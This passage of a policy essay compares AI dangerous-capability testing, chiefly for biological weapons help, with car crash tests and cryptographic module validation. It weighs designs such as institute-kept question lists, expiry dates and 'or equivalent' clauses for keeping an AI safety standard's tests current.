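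AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a fair point about refund policies that an agent makes up, which could produce claims every month. The point is much weaker for a biological attack, where there may be no claims for years and then one far larger than a start-up could pay.

### What a crash test measures

The US government's frontal crash rule is a degree 6 clause with a maximum, like the sample clause on biology questions. A car hits a rigid barrier with dummies in the front seats, and sensors record how violently each dummy's head slows down. Engineers then calculate the Head Injury Criterion:

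HIC = the largest value of *t* × *a*²·⁵

where *t* is a stretch of the crash lasting at most 0.015 seconds and *a* is the average acceleration of the head during it, in multiples of gravity. For an average-sized male dummy the limit is 700. If the head undergoes a steady 60 g for 0.015 seconds, the result is about 418 and the car passes. At 80 g it is about 859 and the car fails.

This works partly because human heads don't change much over time, so researchers could link the measurements to injuries once and keep using the results. Laboratories can also check their equipment. Before a test, technicians drop the dummy's head 376 mm onto a steel plate, and the peak acceleration must fall between 225 and 275 g. If it doesn't, the dummy needs repair. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is responsible for the test. It can buy a car from an ordinary dealer, have a laboratory crash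 it, and order a recall if the car fails.

Named crash tests still become outdated. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005. In 2017 a later version of much the same car got zero stars, because Euro NCAP had made its tests harder and added new ones.

Car makers also build for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well. The next year it announced passenger-side ratings, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen that side too.

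Legally required safety tests for cars change slowly, while rating organisations can add a test without needing approval from a legislature or a vote among countries. These organisations can influence carmakers because buyers care about surviving a crash, but buyers of chatbots have less reason to care whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon.

### A test with 10⁷⁷ questions

A cryptographic module is hardware or software that encrypts data, such as the chip in a security key. American federal agencies generally have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratories' reports and issue the validation certificates.

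Part of the test is unusually hard to cheat. An encryption method such as AES takes a secret key and a block of data and turns them into a scrambled block, and there is exactly one right answer. NIST's server sends the laboratory fresh inputs and checks the outputs. With a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block, the number of possible questions is

2¹²⁸ × 2¹²⁸ = 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷

so nobody can memorise them. The method is public and the questions are disposable, and the only practical way to pass is to encrypt correctly.

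The programme is based on ISO/IEC 19790, a standard from JTC 1, the parent committee of the AI subcommittee SC 42. An annex lists approved encryption methods, but a national validation authority can replace that list with its own, so NIST can drop a weak method without a vote on the international standard. Certificates normally move to a historical list after five years.

The programme has had failures too. In 2017 researchers found that a widely used software library from the chip maker Infineon did its calculations correctly but generated keys that attackers could work out. Chips with the library had been certified, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards were affected. Validation can also take more than a year. Since a certificate covers a particular version, a company that fixes a security hole may have to choose between the certified version and the fixed one. An AI developer that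 changes its model every month would face that choice constantly.

### What AI evaluations lack

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares AI standards with those in established industries. Engineers can break traditional software into simple components and check each one. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that machine learning systems are more like the human body than an engine, because nobody designed their internal workings by hand. People have to judge these systems by intensive testing, which is a poor guide to how they will behave in new situations.

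A standard can be precise about things nobody fully understands. The EU's rules for evaluating medical tests for diseases such as HIV, for example, specify how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should use the test, what to measure and which thresholds to reach. These rules work because evaluators can get blood samples they already know to be infected or healthy. The closest equivalent for AI is a collection of models with planted abilities or flaws, which researchers have only begun to build.

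AI also has no counterpart to the head-drop test for crash-test dummies. When two laboratories disagree about a model, as Singapore's and Korea's did, they have no widely accepted reference model they can use to find out which set-up is at fault. Governments have institutes that test models, but no authority accredits laboratories for dangerous-capability evaluations in general, and none owns a common test that it can change.

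Finding a stable target is less of a problem, at least for trials with beginners, because the steps needed to grow a microbe change very slowly.

Pouget and Zuhdi also describe how IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, avoids imposing the same work on everyone. It has four "safety integrity levels", based on how much harm a failure could do, and each level has its own required measures. An AI standard could do the same. A supermarket's banana forecast would be at the lowest level, with no test for biological weapons, and the most capable general-purpose models would be at the highest. The supermarket's representatives would then have no reason to object to the clause.

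### Six ways to replace a test

Each of the following designs keeps a requirement in place while the test used to check it changes. The update speeds for an institute's list and for common specifications are estimates.

| Design | Who updates the test | How fast | Secret questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test-method document | The standards committee | At least 18 weeks, often two years or more | No, because the document is public | Countries can still block a change |
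| Maintenance agency or registry | A body that ISO or IEC appoints | Days to months | Only under a new policy | Existing agencies look after codes and numbers |
| List kept by a regulator or AI institute | The regulator or institute | Weeks | Yes | Politics, and different lists in different countries |
| Common specifications | The European Commission, with member states | Probably a year or more | Not in the text, though it could name a body to hold them | Available only when standards have failed |
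| Named minimum "or equivalent" | The committee updates the minimum | Developers can switch as soon as they prove equivalence | Yes, in the substitute | Someone has to judge equivalence |
| Expiry date on each test | Nobody has to act to retire it | Automatic | Easier, since they need protection only until the date | A gap if the replacement is late |

The first and most ordinary design is to put the test method in a separate document. Under clauses 5.7 and 6.3 of the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a test method that suits several types of product should have its own document, and a committee can divide a subject into parts and revise them separately. A dispute over how to grade biology answers would then not affect the rest of the standard. The document could be a Technical Specification, which is quicker to revise, but even then it would suit a protocol better than a set of questions, which could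 leak at any time.

A maintenance agency can update a standard more quickly. ISO keeps its list of country codes current this way, and a Swiss company, SIX, does the same for currency codes. South Sudan became independent in July 2011 and received its code, SS, the following month. But ISO takes the names of countries from the United Nations, so it doesn't have to settle disputes about them itself. No comparable body decides which tests detect a dangerous model, so an agency for AI tests would have to make the judgements that the standards committee had avoided.

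### Giving the list to an institute

Encryption is the precedent for a list kept by a public authority. For AI, *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes a European benchmarking institute to take up questions that the committee JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The committee would keep writing standards about procedures and documents, and the institute would add more substantive ones. Galvagna interviewed only a few experts and wrote before the AI Act was final. Article 15 of the final Act only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, in cooperation with organisations that specialise in measurement.

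The government AI institutes could keep the list of tests current, since they already have the tests and the staff. Kristina Fort argued in 2024 that AI safety institutes are well placed to contribute to international standards. She proposed three tracks, one for the countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, one that adds China, and one open to the whole world. The smallest group would probably agree fastest, but a list that China had no part in would have little influence on Chinese developers.

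An authority that keeps the list can also misuse it. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a back door. NIST moved to drop the method only in 2014, after documents that Edward Snowden leaked suggested the National Security Agency had done so. The researchers could identify the risk because the method was public. If an AI institute keeps its test questions secret, outsiders can't check whether they are too easy or favour a national champion.

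One remedy is for the institute to publish each set of questions when it retires the set, as exam boards do with old papers. Some biology questions would be too dangerous to publish, but the institute could show those to vetted researchers. Institutes in other countries could also check the sets that are still in use.

### When the Commission writes the rules

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The EU had earlier set common specifications for HIV tests. Galvagna recommends using this power to address rights and safety concerns that standards leave out. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest using it for fundamental rights, where standards committees feel they lack both the expertise and the authority to set thresholds. For example, a specification might require a company to investigate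 if a hiring system's scores consistently differed by 20% between men and women.

Before the Commission can adopt a specification under Article 41, it must have requested a standard and been refused, received it late or found it inadequate. There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission hasn't requested a standard for dangerous capabilities, so it can't yet use Article 41 for them. If it did eventually adopt a specification, any later change would need another vote by member states.

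### Equivalents and expiry dates

The words "or equivalent" let a developer use a better test before the committee has heard of it, but equivalence is hard to prove. Suppose an authority keeps ten reference models known to be dangerous and requires any substitute test to flag all ten. A mediocre test that catches each model with 80% probability would meet this requirement about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A very good test that catches each with 95% probability would meet it only about 60% of the time. The authority would need far more than ten models to distinguish the two tests reliably.

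An expiry date retires an old test even if the committee never gets round to removing it. If a standard barred the use of a question set after December 2027, a pass in 2028 would no longer mislead anyone. But if no replacement were ready, developers would have no test to run, and a developer that disliked testing might be slow to help write the next one.

A fairly simple solution is to make the fallback more expensive than the test. If developers had to run a trial with beginners whenever no current question set existed, they would want the new questions to arrive on time.

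### A clause that could last

The most workable combination puts the method in a separate document, leaves the questions to a public authority, and gives each set an expiry date and a fallback:

"Before releasing a model at level 4, the developer shall have an accredited laboratory test whether it can help with biological weapons, using the method in Part 2."

- The laboratory shall use a question set from the validation authority's current list, and shall not use one that joined the list more than 12 months earlier.
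- The developer may use a different set if the authority has confirmed that it is at least as good at identifying dangerous reference models.
- If the list contains no valid set, the laboratory shall run the beginners' trial in Annex B.
- The developer shall publish the result, its margin of error and the name of the set."

Level 4, the highest level, as in IEC 61508, would cover only the most capable models. Each country would designate its own validation authority, as with encryption, and a country without an AI institute could adopt another country's list. An auditor could check every line without being a biology expert.

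The standard would reach degree 4, and the list would supply the dataset that degree 5 requires. Under the clause, a legislature or regulator would set any pass mark.

The 12-month figure comes from the earlier calculation, in which yearly renewal did slightly better than free choice. If keeping a test set secret doubled the time it took to lose half its power, the average chance of catching a dangerous capability would rise from 58% to 68%.

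Several things could still go wrong. Developers would choose and pay the laboratory, so the authority would have to read the reports and withdraw accreditation from careless laboratories. An authority short of money might relist old questions under a new name. A committee would also have to let a body outside its control make the standard stricter. JTC 1 has accepted this for encryption, but SC 42 has never had to consider it for the danger a model poses.
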